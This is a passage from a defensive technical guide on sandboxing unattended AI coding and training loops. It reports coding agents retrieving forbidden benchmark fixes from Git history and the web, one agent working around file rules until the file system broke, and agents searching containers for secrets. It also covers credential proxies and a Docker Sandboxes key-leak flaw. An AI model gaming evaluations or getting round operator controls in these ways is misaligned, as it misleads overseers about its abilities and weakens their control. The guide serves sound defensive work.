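Huang and colleagues say that the controls address only part of the problem and are not a general defence against destructive behaviour, such as triggering kernel bugs. After they introduced the file rules, one agent tried to get around them, which damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. Their experiments cover loading speed, memory and processor use, but not the access controls. The paper therefore shows that per-task rules are practical at a very large scale, but does not report how often agents tried to get around the rules or how often the rules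 stopped them.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. Its defaults suit a developer who is present to respond to questions and warnings, so an unattended loop needs different settings.

| Default behaviour | Change for an unattended loop |
|---|---|
| Commands can write only to the working directory | Keep the scoring code and traces outside it |
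| Commands can read almost the whole computer, including common credential files | Deny the home directory and the scoring folder, then allow the project |
| No site is on the allowlist, and Claude Code asks about each new one | List the necessary sites and use managed settings to refuse all others |
| If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it | Set `failIfUnavailable` to true, so that Claude Code refuses to start |
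| If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it outside | Set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false |
| Commands inherit the environment variables of the main process, including any credentials | Start the session without credentials in its environment |

The most dangerous default for a loop is to keep running without the sandbox when the sandbox cannot start. One missing software package on a new machine is enough to cause this. The loop would produce scores as usual, with only a warning that nobody may read until the next morning.

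Even with strict settings, the sandbox covers only the commands that Claude runs through its shell tools and a related monitoring tool. The built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks run directly on the host. Anthropic therefore says the sandbox is not enough on its own for fully unattended runs. It recommends running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime, which applies the same kernel limits to everything in the session.

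If the runtime finds no settings file at start-up, it blocks the network and permits writing only to a few folders. If the file is invalid, the runtime does not start. However, Claude Code needs write access to its own configuration folders, which can hold hooks and permission rules for later sessions. The runtime blocks some of the dangerous writes by itself, but the operator has to deny the others.

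This protection is weaker on Linux than on macOS. On macOS, the runtime checks its list of protected files at the time of each write. On Linux, it builds the list once at launch, so it doesn't protect the configuration of a repository that the agent creates or downloads later. A loop on Linux should give each session a fresh configuration folder and discard it afterwards.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's internal use. The figure measures convenience, and Anthropic doesn't say how it made the comparison or whether harmful actions became rarer. It is still encouraging for unattended loops. Commands can run inside the sandbox without approval, so the drop in prompts suggests that most everyday development work fits within the sandbox's limits.

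### Separate sandboxes for the optimiser and the candidate

When one agent starts another, the second can inherit access that the operator didn't intend it to have. An optimiser needs to read old traces and edit the candidate's source code. If it launches the candidate from its own shell, the candidate inherits the optimiser's file access and can read those traces too. Claude Code's subagents, which a session starts to handle part of its work, also use the session's sandbox settings.

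A program outside both sandboxes should therefore start them. It can give the optimiser write access to the candidate's folder, read-only access to the traces and a channel to its model. When the optimiser submits a version, the program starts a new container for the candidate, with a disposable copy of the task's repository and no traces. Once the candidate has finished, the program copies the changed code into a third container and runs the scoring tests there. The candidate never had access to that container, so it cannot have left a running process or an altered test program there.

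## Network bans in reinforcement learning

Answer retrieval during reinforcement learning does lasting harm because it changes the model as well as the score. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE* that a stricter harness can correct an inflated score, but a model that has learned to retrieve answers needs retraining.

Removing the shell to prevent retrieval is rarely practical. Liu and colleagues trained small coding models in a harness with only two tools, one for running shell commands and one for replacing text in a file, so the models could search the repository and run tests only through the shell. Neither task needs the internet if the container already holds the project's packages, so the operator can usually block network access and leave the shell available.

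### Why the reward favours retrieval

The reward for a software task normally depends only on the final code. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, a study of coding agents at Alibaba, write the reward for a patch *p* on a task *x* in essentially this form:

$$r(x,p)=\mathbb{I}\big[\text{apply}(p)\ \wedge\ \mathcal{V}_{\text{F2P}}\ \wedge\ \mathcal{V}_{\text{P2P}}\big]$$

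The reward is 1 if the patch applies cleanly, the tests that failed before the fix now pass ($\mathcal{V}_{\text{F2P}}$), and the tests that passed before still pass ($\mathcal{V}_{\text{P2P}}$). Otherwise it is 0. A copy of the published fix almost certainly earns a reward of 1, because the task's builders checked that this fix passes the tests.

Training then compares several runs of the same task. Liu and colleagues give each run *i* in a group of *G* runs an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean:

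$$A^{(i)}=R^{(i)}-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R^{(j)}$$

The update makes the choices in runs with a positive advantage more probable and those in runs with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose honest attempts at a task succeed 40 per cent of the time, attempts that retrieve the fix succeed 95 per cent of the time, and the model retrieves in 10 per cent of its runs. The mean reward is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.455. The average advantage is then 0.95 − 0.455 = +0.495 for retrieval and 0.40 − 0.455 = −0.055 for honest work. Honest runs that succeed still have a positive advantage, but the more numerous honest failures outweigh them, so on balance training shifts the model towards retrieval.

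The shift continues as retrieval spreads, because honest work has to compete with a rising average:

| Share of runs that retrieve | Mean reward | Average advantage of retrieval | Average advantage of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.455 | +0.495 | −0.055 |
| 50% | 0.675 | +0.275 | −0.275 |
| 90% | 0.895 | +0.055 | −0.495 |

These figures assume a large group. Liu and colleagues used groups of eight in their main experiments, so each run's own reward has a weight of one eighth in the group mean. This shrinks both average advantages by an eighth but doesn't change their signs.

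The incentive to retrieve a fix is strongest on tasks the model cannot solve. If all eight runs fail, they have the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues' system drops the group, and the model learns nothing from the task. If one run retrieves the fix and passes, its advantage is +0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125, so training reinforces retrieval.

Blocking retrieval reverses the incentive. If the 10 per cent of runs that try to retrieve all fail, the mean reward falls to 0.36, so trying to retrieve has an advantage of −0.36 and honest work has an advantage of +0.04.

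Liu and colleagues trained a model with 9 billion parameters in containers that still held each project's full Git history, including the commit with the fix. The share of runs that used a Git command to reach past the task's starting point rose from about 5 per cent at step 10 to 99 per cent by step 200. Looking ahead in this way raised mean reward by 0.30. Using such a command doesn't prove that the model copied the fix, but a gain of that size is hard to explain otherwise.

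This was one training run, so the speed of the rise may not be typical, but the arithmetic does predict a rise. In a separate test without this training, Liu and colleagues found that a 9-billion-parameter model was much less likely to exploit an open environment than a larger model was. A low rate of retrieval before training is therefore poor evidence that a model will not use an open route during training.

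A network ban would not have prevented any of this, because the history was inside the container. Whoever closes the network also has to remove the copies of the answer already in the container.

### How often agents retrieve answers

In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 26 combinations of agent and model would use a reference implementation they had been told not to retrieve. They used SusVibes, a benchmark that asks agents to add features to real projects. The prompt explicitly prohibited retrieving the reference, but the containers kept the projects' history and had network access. A rule-based filter flagged suspicious traces, and a language model then checked each flagged trace for whether the agent had found and used the reference.

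Agents retrieved the reference in 16 per cent of 5,174 runs despite the prohibition. One model did so in 40 per cent of its runs. The true figures may be a little higher, since the second model never read the traces that the filter missed. Agents mostly retrieved the reference from Git history, but some also found the finished code in installed copies of the package, including in the Python environment of the agent's own harness, where few operators would check.

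In an audit by Cursor, which makes coding agents and its own model, Composer 2.5, Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved benchmark answers mainly from the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the audit, in which a model reviewed 731 Opus traces without being given the pass or fail results. The traces came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from past changes to real repositories. In 57 per cent of them, Opus found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9 per cent, it extracted the fix from the repository's history. Liu and colleagues restate these figures as shares of the cheating runs, but Jain gives them as shares of all runs. Among the runs that solved their task, 63 per cent had retrieved the answer.

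Cursor then removed the history, restricted the network and ran the benchmarks again. The table shows the share of tasks that passed.

| Benchmark | Model | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% |
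| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% |

These figures come from Cursor, a vendor, but they don't favour its own model, which had the largest fall. Some of each fall may come from losing legitimate uses of the network, such as reading documentation. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on either benchmark, which suggests that this effect is small, at least for that model. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. Operators of unattended loops are likely to give that instruction.

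Liu and colleagues ran a smaller audit with a 27-billion-parameter model and 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro. The model solved 39 tasks in open containers but cheated on 19 of them. It took the fix from Git history in 17 trials and fetched source code over the network in 7, with some overlap. It solved 30 tasks in sealed containers, where the researchers found no cheating.

In both audits, sealing the environment lowered the models' scores far less than the amount of retrieval would suggest. Liu and colleagues' model cheated on 19 tasks but solved only nine fewer when it couldn't cheat. Opus retrieved the answer in 63 per cent of its successes, which is about 55 per cent of all tasks, and its score fell by 14 points. If sealing affected only those tasks, Opus could solve roughly three quarters of them by itself. So the models often looked up answers they could have found themselves. In training,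 looking up answers this way replaces practice in a skill the model partly has, which is when practice is most useful.

Retrieval also makes progress harder to measure. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Newer Claude models gained more from an open environment than older ones, so some of that rise may come from better searching. A gap of 14 or even 21 points would still explain less than half of the 57-point rise.

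### Closing both routes

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* identifies the same two routes, Git history and the network, for any agent with an unrestricted shell. Agents also use these routes when training on artificial bugs. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on tasks from SWE-smith, a dataset of bugs inserted into real projects. These bugs have no published fix, but a model can solve the tasks by copying the original code, which is online. Agent Lightning's monitoring system recorded every run, and AI agents that reviewed the records found the model taking source code from Git history, GitHub and package downloads.

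The four projects closed the routes in different ways:

| Project | Repository history | Network during the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic-SWE | Removes everything after the task's starting point | Blocks outbound traffic, except to the training system and a package proxy |
| AuraForge | Replaces the whole history with a single commit | Blocks internet and package-manager access at the level of commands |
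| Agent Lightning | Disables Git and hides its folder | Blocks outbound traffic, except to allowlisted services |
| Cursor | Replaces the history with a single commit and restores it for scoring | Blocks outbound traffic, except to package registries through a proxy |

The safest option is to give the agent a Git history with only a single commit. Wang and colleagues first tried hiding only the commits that contained the reference implementation, but agents kept exploiting the others. A feature usually develops over many commits by different people, so the remaining ones can still reveal much of it. Arctic-SWE's method lets the model consult earlier history, as a programmer would, but it takes more care. Deleting a Git branch removes only its name, and the commits stay on disk until a clean-up, so Liu and colleagues delete the names, the links to other servers and the log of past positions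 before forcing that clean-up. Disabling Git altogether is the bluntest option, and it gives the model no practice with a tool it will need in real work.

Blocking commands is the weakest of the network controls. He et al. saw their model download source code from inside Python programs, which a rule blocking download commands could easily miss. A network rule enforced outside the container, such as the one DSec applies in the kernel, covers those programs. The package proxies, like any package mirror, need a cut-off date because the same model also used the package installer to obtain source code.

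Controls like these can fail without anyone noticing. Arctic-SWE's clean-up of the history tolerates errors so that a slow step does not stop a run. The clean-up was missing from one earlier training run, and Liu and colleagues discovered this only after 240 steps. They now check the result by confirming that no branch names or links to other servers remain. Each container also tries to contact the cloud provider's metadata service at start-up, and the run fails immediately if the service answers. This check protects secrets as well as the score, because the service can hand out login credentials.

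The tests also need protection. In Liu and colleagues' open containers, the model read the reference tests in 13 of 60 trials. Wang and colleagues keep their security tests out of the container while the agent works. They then start a fresh container, apply the agent's solution without its edits to any files the tests use, and add the tests last. Zhao and colleagues withhold the reference patch and the hidden test results from the agent. They also audit the tasks and use anti-hacking controls while the agent runs.

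### What the ban costs

Some tasks stop working offline. Nine of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that contact outside websites, so even the correct fix fails them in a sealed container. Liu and colleagues excluded these nine and eight others with unrelated defects. In training, such a task would waste computing time because every run in the group would fail, providing no training signal. For SWE-bench Pro, they block the network while the agent works and open a package proxy during scoring. An operator can do the same when only the tests need a download.

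Models still learn a good deal under these restrictions. Liu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model improved from 47.4 to 65.0 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and He and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model improved from 41.8 to 56.4 per cent. Neither result isolates the effect of the ban, so the models might have learned some things faster with access to documentation.

The stronger objection is that programmers use the internet, and a model trained offline gets no practice at using it well. Jain accepts this and argues for sealing only on tasks taken from the history of public repositories. Cursor prefers tasks from private repositories for its own evaluations, because agents can use their normal tools when the answer isn't online. The same reasoning could support some web access in training, on tasks with no published answer. But an egress rule is also meant to prevent data leaks and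 harm to other people's servers, so an allowlist of documentation sites would be a better starting point than an open connection.

### Attempts that continue offline

Blocking network access stops models from retrieving material online, but it does not stop them from trying. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine models in containers with no network connection and no later commits in the history. The agents could read the code but not change it. Gui chose 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Each model attempted each task three times.

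At least one model searched for the answer on 18 of the 20 tasks. The models differed widely, as the results for the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks show:

| Model | Tasks with at least one attempt, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 9 each |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 each |
| GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4 each |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 each |

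The last two models have one entry each, for searching installed packages on a task about a broken build. Gui regards this as ordinary engineering. Other entries may be innocent too. Gui counts listing the system's source and library folders among the most serious attempts, but a programmer might do this to see which libraries are available. The table also combines three runs per task, so it overstates how often a model would search in a single run.

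Some traces show intent more clearly. One model reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole repository and rewind it to an earlier commit, so it looked for the later commits. Another remembered that the project had already fixed the bug and tried to download the corrected file. When that failed, it worked out the fix from the code.

Gui attributes the habit to training environments that leaked answers. He did not train any models, so this remains an interpretation, but the rise from 5 to 99 per cent in Liu and colleagues' unprotected run shows that training can produce such a habit. The reward example suggests why the habit might then survive in a sealed environment. Suppose a model searches for the answer, finds nothing, and then solves the task honestly as often as it would have without searching. The search has an average advantage of zero, so training neither strengthens nor removes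 it. Only the wasted time discourages the search, unless the operator adds a penalty. Sealing the environment from the first training run is therefore better than closing it after the habit appears.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are hard to reconcile. Gui found almost no attempts and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, whereas Cursor's audit found the same model retrieving answers in most of its runs. The two tests differed in harness, prompt and tasks, and Cursor used the model's "max" setting. The most important difference may be that Cursor's environment was open. A model that gives up quickly when it sees no route to the answer could still use one that is available, so good behaviour in a sealed container does not justify unsealing it.

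Instructions help somewhat. Gui cites earlier audits in which models kept trying after the network was closed, but tried less when the prompt named the forbidden sources. The 16 per cent in Wang and colleagues' test shows how much retrieval can remain when the routes are open, even though the prompt prohibited it.

A sealed container also does not fix weak tests. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 training tasks and found 5,351 on which a plausible but wrong patch received the full reward. They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. The copy trained with the new tests scored 59.1 per cent on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the copy trained with the old tests never exceeded 55.5 per cent in 350 steps. An operator who has closed the network may gain more from improving the tests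 than from tightening the sandbox further.

The searches Gui recorded found nothing because the containers held nothing of value. Some agents searched well beyond the repository, including temporary folders, package caches and the place where the container would keep mounted secrets. Gui points out that on a developer's own machine, the same searches would reach the home directory, other repositories and login credentials. Any credentials they found would enter the trace even with the network closed.

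## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

A key that never enters the sandbox cannot get into a prompt, a trace or the next candidate, whatever commands the agent runs. Keeping keys out is therefore more reliable than redaction, which has to recognise a secret in a mass of text. But some work in an optimisation loop, mainly model calls, needs credentials, so the operator also has to give agents access without giving them the key.

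### Where agents come across secrets

Developers' machines hold secrets in predictable places. Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem* describes a malicious software package that looked for `.env` files (lists of a program's settings), SSH keys (which log in to remote computers), cloud configuration, and tokens for GitHub and npm. If the package found a coding agent on the machine, it had the agent do the search, since the agent could usually read all these files. An agent can just as easily open one of these files by accident while looking for a setting.

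| Place | Typical secret | Tools that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys for models and cloud services | Shell, including any test or script it starts |
| Configuration files in the project | Database passwords | File reading, search, shell |
| Home directory | SSH keys, cloud logins, registry tokens | File reading, search, shell |
| Repository history | A key that someone committed and later deleted | Shell, through Git |
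| Command lines | A password typed as part of a command | Shell |
| Tool results | A token in an error message, log or web page | Any tool, including network and MCP tools |
| Container image | A key copied in while building the image | File reading, shell |

A password typed into a command can leak in several ways. The harness records the command in the trace, the shell may keep it in a history file, and other programs can often see it in the list of running processes. If a user approves the command for later sessions, the harness may also save it in the project's settings.

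A write tool can spread secrets even though it doesn't reveal them. An optimiser that finds a working token in a trace might copy it into the next candidate's code to stop a login error, and later candidates would inherit it.

Container images deserve attention because most candidates run in one and teams often share them. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 images containing decoy keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), OpenAI and Anthropic. In the first round of 100 images, bots used more than half of the AWS keys within a minute of publication and all of them within 15 minutes. An operator who publishes an image containing a real key will probably not notice before a bot uses it.

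### Removing secrets the run does not need

The strongest measure is to leave the secret out of the task. If a test needs a database, the operator can start a local one with invented data and a password that opens nothing else. If an agent needs information from a private service, a program can fetch it beforehand and supply it as text, as Xie and colleagues did with the results of automated checks in MATHLIBPR. Several projects replace a repository's history with a single commit to stop agents from retrieving answers, which also removes keys that someone committed and later deleted. Keys in the current files remain, so the operator needs to search those files before the run.

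The operator should also start each process with an emptied environment. A new program normally receives a copy of its parent's environment variables, so a key in a developer's start-up file passes to the terminal, the harness, the test runner and the tests. On Linux and macOS, this command starts the tests with only two variables:

```
env -i PATH=/usr/bin:/bin HOME=/work/home pytest
```

The `-i` option discards all inherited environment variables, and the rest of the line adds back the program search path and a home directory. This is an allowlist. A denylist that removed only variables with "KEY" or "TOKEN" in their names would miss a `DATABASE_URL` containing a password.

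Keeping secrets out of Claude Code's reach requires removing them from the environment before the session starts. Clearing the environment only for each command leaves the harness's own variables in place, and commands running under the same user account may be able to read them unless the sandbox has a separate process space.

New features can put secrets back within the agent's reach. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in microVMs, gained SSH access on 24 July 2026. Five days later, Docker (2026) released a fix because SSH sessions were passing keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub from the developer's environment into the sandbox by default. An operator can catch this by listing the environment variables from inside the sandbox after each upgrade. The list should show only their names, because printing the values would write any secrets into the trace.

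Hiding credential files protects keys that remain on disk after the environment variables are cleared. A fresh container can have an empty home directory, so there may be nothing to hide. On a developer's machine, hiding the whole home directory and then allowing the few folders the agent needs is safer than listing every credential file, since each new program may add a file that isn't on the list.

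### Tokens with a short life and a narrow purpose

Some tasks need a working credential, for example to download a private repository. The operator can issue a token that permits only that download and expires soon afterwards. The agent can still read the token and print it into the trace, but the token in an old trace will have expired.

The decoy experiment gives some idea of how well an expiry date can protect a key. A one-hour lifetime would not have protected the AWS keys, because bots tried them all within 15 minutes. The OpenAI keys received small bursts of requests after each publication, then almost none for several weeks. About a month after the last publication, someone used one key to consume over 18 million input tokens in less than a day, which emptied the account. A key with a one-day lifetime would have expired long before then.

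Narrow permissions also helped. In the second round, which used the other 200 images, Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis restricted what some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys could do, and nobody used a restricted key to consume model tokens. They conclude that the bots can distinguish restricted keys from open ones. But this evidence concerns thieves looking for something to use or resell, and an agent inside a loop may have a use for exactly the access that a restricted key gives.

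### One request through a credential proxy

A credential proxy lets the agent use a service without holding even a short-lived token. Suppose a candidate harness runs in a sandbox and has to call Anthropic's model. The operator stores the real key on the host, and the harness builds an ordinary request with a placeholder where the key would go. Docker Sandboxes uses the text `proxy-managed` as the placeholder (Faisal, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*). The placeholder is useless to anyone who prints or steals it.

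The request leaves the sandbox through the proxy, which must be the only way out. The proxy checks the request's destination before forwarding it. In NVIDIA's version, each network rule names both a destination and the program that may contact it, so a script started by the harness doesn't get the harness's permission to reach a service. NVIDIA's proxy also removes any credential the agent supplied, so the agent can't use a key it found elsewhere to reach the model under another account.

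The proxy then takes the real key from the host's store, adds it to the request and sends the request to the provider over an encrypted connection. It passes the model's answer back to the sandbox. The key never enters the sandbox's memory, files or environment, so a trace recorded there cannot contain it, unless the service repeats the request's headers in its reply, as some debugging services do. A proxy should never add a key to a request for such a service.

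The same method hides the model key from a third-party harness. Claude Code, for example, needs a key to call its model, but the commands it runs would inherit that key from its environment. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* describes how to prevent this by sending Claude Code's traffic through a proxy.

A credential proxy also puts many keys in one program, so that program's logs and crash reports need protection. Docker, for example, excluded its host program from Windows error reporting so that a crash report could not capture keys from memory.

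### Limits on what the access can do

An agent that cannot read a key can still do whatever the key permits. If a proxy adds a GitHub token with full permissions to every request for GitHub, the agent can delete a branch as easily as if it held the token itself. The proxy therefore needs limits on the destination, the operation and the quantity. For an optimisation loop, it could follow this procedure:

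```
forward(request):
    remove any credential the sandbox supplied
    if the destination is not approved for this service:  REFUSE
    if the operation is not on the service's list:        REFUSE
    if the request would exceed the run's budget:         REFUSE
    add the service's key and send the request
    record the service, destination, operation and usage
    return the reply
```

Formal argues that domain-level limits are often too coarse, so the proxy must also inspect the request's contents. Docker's network rules, for instance, can match a URL's path and query. Docker (2026) made the matching case-insensitive in November, so rules that relied on case may now allow or block different requests than before.

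For model calls, the operation includes the model's name and options such as web search. Otherwise, a candidate could raise its score by calling a stronger model than the one under test.

Quantity limits contain both theft and runaway loops. If a token allows *r* units of use per minute and lasts *T* minutes, and the proxy enforces a total budget *B*, the most that anyone can consume is

$$U_{\max}=\min(B,\ rT)$$

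An access token that lasts an hour permits 12 million model tokens at 200,000 a minute. A budget like the one Mukherjee and Tanjim set in their candidates' sandbox would cap that at 100,000. The budget has to count tokens as well as calls, because the OpenAI key that lost over 18 million tokens in a day lost them in 143 requests, which Mukherjee and Tanjim's separate limit of 200 calls would have allowed.

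### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

A credential proxy protects a key only as well as it checks the key's destination. On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in that check, CVE-2026-136998, found by Payton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs. It affected third-party kits, packages that set up an agent or tool inside a Docker sandbox. When a developer approved a kit's use of a service, Docker Sandboxes recorded the destinations that could receive the key. According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the proxy did not enforce those destinations when it replaced the placeholder with the key. If a later version of the kit named a different destination, the proxy could send the real key there. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* likewise describes a kit that needed approval only once.

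The flaw was present from version 0.43.0 until it was fixed in 0.55.0. Docker had released version 0.39.0 on 19 August, so the flaw was in circulation for less than three and a half months. It affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Docker rated its severity at 5.6 out of 10, while Endor Labs rated it 8.2, according to Faisal. An attacker could exploit it only if a developer had already approved the service and then started the altered kit, which people who use third-party kits do routinely.

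PCQuest reports that Kennedy demonstrated the flaw with a test credential and that the published findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. The lack of reported thefts is only mildly reassuring because, as SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) points out, the logs did not record that the proxy had added a key to a request. A developer who checked them would have seen an ordinary permitted connection. Anyone who ran third-party kits on the affected versions therefore needs to check the provider's usage and billing records, and replace the keys if anything seems wrong.

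The microVM's isolation made no difference here because the proxy on the host sent the key. The problem was that an approval stayed valid after what it covered had changed. An approval should name the service, the exact destination and the version of the kit. The proxy should check all three each time it adds a key, and treat the approval as invalid if any of them differs.

Docker had already moved in this direction. From version 0.51.0 on 3 November, custom secrets without a listed destination stopped working, and an upgrade later that month could require users to reconfirm existing kit permissions. Version 0.55.0 treats an approval as missing if it has no recorded destination, according to IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report. This is the right default, because an incomplete record then causes a failed request instead of a leaked key.

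An optimisation loop makes stale approvals more likely. A third-party kit may change once a month, but a harness optimiser changes its candidate every round, including any network settings in the candidate's folder. The operator should fix the proxy's allowed destinations before the first round and store them where neither the optimiser nor the candidate can write. The proxy must not take destinations from the candidate's folder. It should refuse any new destination, because nobody is present to approve it.

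### Apache Magpie's layers

*Secure agent setup*, from Apache Magpie, combines most of these measures on a developer's own computer. Magpie is a framework for agents that handle unpublished reports of software vulnerabilities, among other things. Its threat model covers an agent that reads a credential file to save the user a step, follows an instruction planted in an incoming report, or starts a program that inherits keys from the user's shell.

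| Layer | Apache Magpie's setting | Adaptation for an unattended loop |
|---|---|---|
| Clean environment | A wrapper starts the agent without inherited credentials | Use it for both the optimiser and the candidate |
| File sandbox | Shell commands cannot read the home directory, apart from listed exceptions | Remove the exceptions for signing keys |
| Tool permissions | Claude Code's own file tools cannot open credential folders, and rules deny download and cloud commands | Use an account with no credentials in its home directory |
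| Confirmation | A person approves pushes, pull requests and other visible changes | Refuse these actions |

The file sandbox hides the whole home directory from shell commands, but it does not cover Claude Code's built-in reading tool. Permission rules restrict that tool, and they block only the folders they name, such as those for AWS and SSH. The tool could therefore still read a credential in any other folder in the home directory. Running the loop under a separate account removes this gap.

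Some of the exceptions exist for the developer's convenience. Apache Magpie lets sandboxed commands read the folder of the encryption program GnuPG and, on macOS, contact the program that holds the user's SSH keys, so that the agent can sign commits and push code. An optimisation loop does not need to sign intermediate versions in a developer's name.

Apache Magpie runs GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, outside the sandbox, where it can read its own token, instead of using a credential proxy for GitHub. The agent can use `gh`, but deny rules forbid it to read the token file or run the command that prints the token. `gh` runs outside the sandbox only when the command line contains nothing except `gh` commands and changes of folder. Any other command line runs in the sandbox, where `gh` fails. For some operations, Apache Magpie goes further and offers a catalogue of fixed commands that take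 their text only from the workspace.

This arrangement hides the token well but depends heavily on a person to answer confirmation prompts. Apache Magpie relies on those prompts to control what `gh` changes, because the sandbox's network allowlist doesn't filter `gh` and includes GitHub anyway. A loop that runs overnight should leave `gh` out and let the program that controls the loop publish the final version.

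Apache Magpie treats its bans on download commands as advisory, partly because it finds that Claude Code checks only the first command in a chain against them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks every command in the chain, so operators should test their installed version. For Codex, Apache Magpie uses the same wrapper and a similar set-up, in which the agent can write to its workspace, has no network access and follows Codex's own command rules.

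Even the complete set-up leaves two ways for secrets to reach the agent. If the agent has to read project files that contain a secret, the set-up cannot hide it. MCP servers that a user has installed for all projects also bring their tokens and tools into the session. Apache Magpie recommends reviewing these servers every quarter, but a loop can instead start without them.

### Credentials for an optimisation run

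A loop needs several credentials, but neither the optimiser nor the candidate has to hold any of them.

| Credential | Who uses it | Where it can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Key for the optimiser's model | The optimiser | In the proxy, with its own budget |
| Key for the candidate's model | The candidate | In the proxy, with a budget for each run |
| Key for a model that grades results | The scoring program | With the scoring program, outside both sandboxes |
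| Access to private repositories | The program that prepares tasks | On the host, which downloads the code before the run |
| Access to a private package registry | The package mirror | In the mirror |
| Account that starts sandboxes and stores traces | The program that controls the loop | On the host |

The simplest arrangement is to run the harness outside the sandbox and send only its commands inside. The harness can then hold the model key, while the commands start with an emptied environment. This works when the optimiser changes only the prompt or the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the operator usually runs the model too, so there may be no provider key to protect.

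When the harness is the candidate, it runs code the optimiser has just written, so it should call its model through the proxy. The proxy can give each sandbox its own channel and identify the run by that channel, which avoids issuing another access token. It can also count the model tokens each run uses. If the score includes cost, as it does in MoMHa, the loop should use the proxy's count, because a candidate could alter a count it keeps itself.

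Separate provider keys for the optimiser, the candidates and the grader let the operator cancel one without stopping the others. They also make theft easier to detect, because the operator can compare the provider's bill for each key with the proxy's record of its use. A much larger bill than the record predicts suggests that someone is using the key elsewhere.

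## Redacting secrets from outputs and traces

Some secrets reach the agent despite these precautions. A test may need credentials for a real database, or a project file may contain an unnoticed key. Redaction replaces such a value with a placeholder before anyone shows, stores or trains on the text. It cannot remove the secret from copies that already exist, so redacting early matters as much as redacting accurately.

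### One password's route through the loop

Suppose a candidate runs a project's tests and the database refuses the connection. The test runner prints this line, which the harness captures as a tool result:

```
connection failed: host=db.internal user=app password=maple7river
```

The password can now travel through the whole loop.

| Where the password is | Where redaction can act | What is already lost |
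|---|---|---|
| Tool result | In the harness, before it adds the result to the prompt | Nothing beyond the machine that ran the tests |
| Model's context | In later requests, by editing the earlier messages | The model's provider has a copy, and the model may have repeated the password in code or commands |
| Stored trace | As the loop writes the trace to disk | The same, plus any copy the candidate saved in a file |
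| Optimiser's reading | As a program copies the trace into the optimiser's folder | Anyone with access to the original trace could have read it |
| New prompt or training set | In a check on the proposed prompt or the dataset | The optimiser's model provider has a copy too |
| Published log | In a last check before publication | All the internal copies remain |

The tool result is the best place to redact secrets, because a password that never enters the prompt cannot reach any later stage. Once the harness sends a password to the provider, the provider's rules determine how long it keeps that copy. In *nopeek*, Spence describes a tool he wrote to keep secrets out of Claude Code's context. He notes that his data would still be stored for 30 days even though he had opted out of training.

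Training is the hardest stage to undo. If a password is in the training set, the model may learn to reproduce it. The operator would then have to go back to an earlier version of the weights, because redacting the text would not remove the password from the model. In reinforcement learning, if a trace is redacted between the run and the update, the model also trains on text that differs from what it read. Redacting each tool result before the model sees it avoids both problems.

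When the harness is the candidate being optimised, the redactor has to run outside it. Otherwise, the optimiser could remove the redaction code because that code doesn't improve the score. The proxy that supplies the model key is a good place for the redactor, since every prompt passes through the proxy on its way to the provider. The optimisation loop can then store the proxy's redacted record as the trace.

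### How detectors recognise a secret

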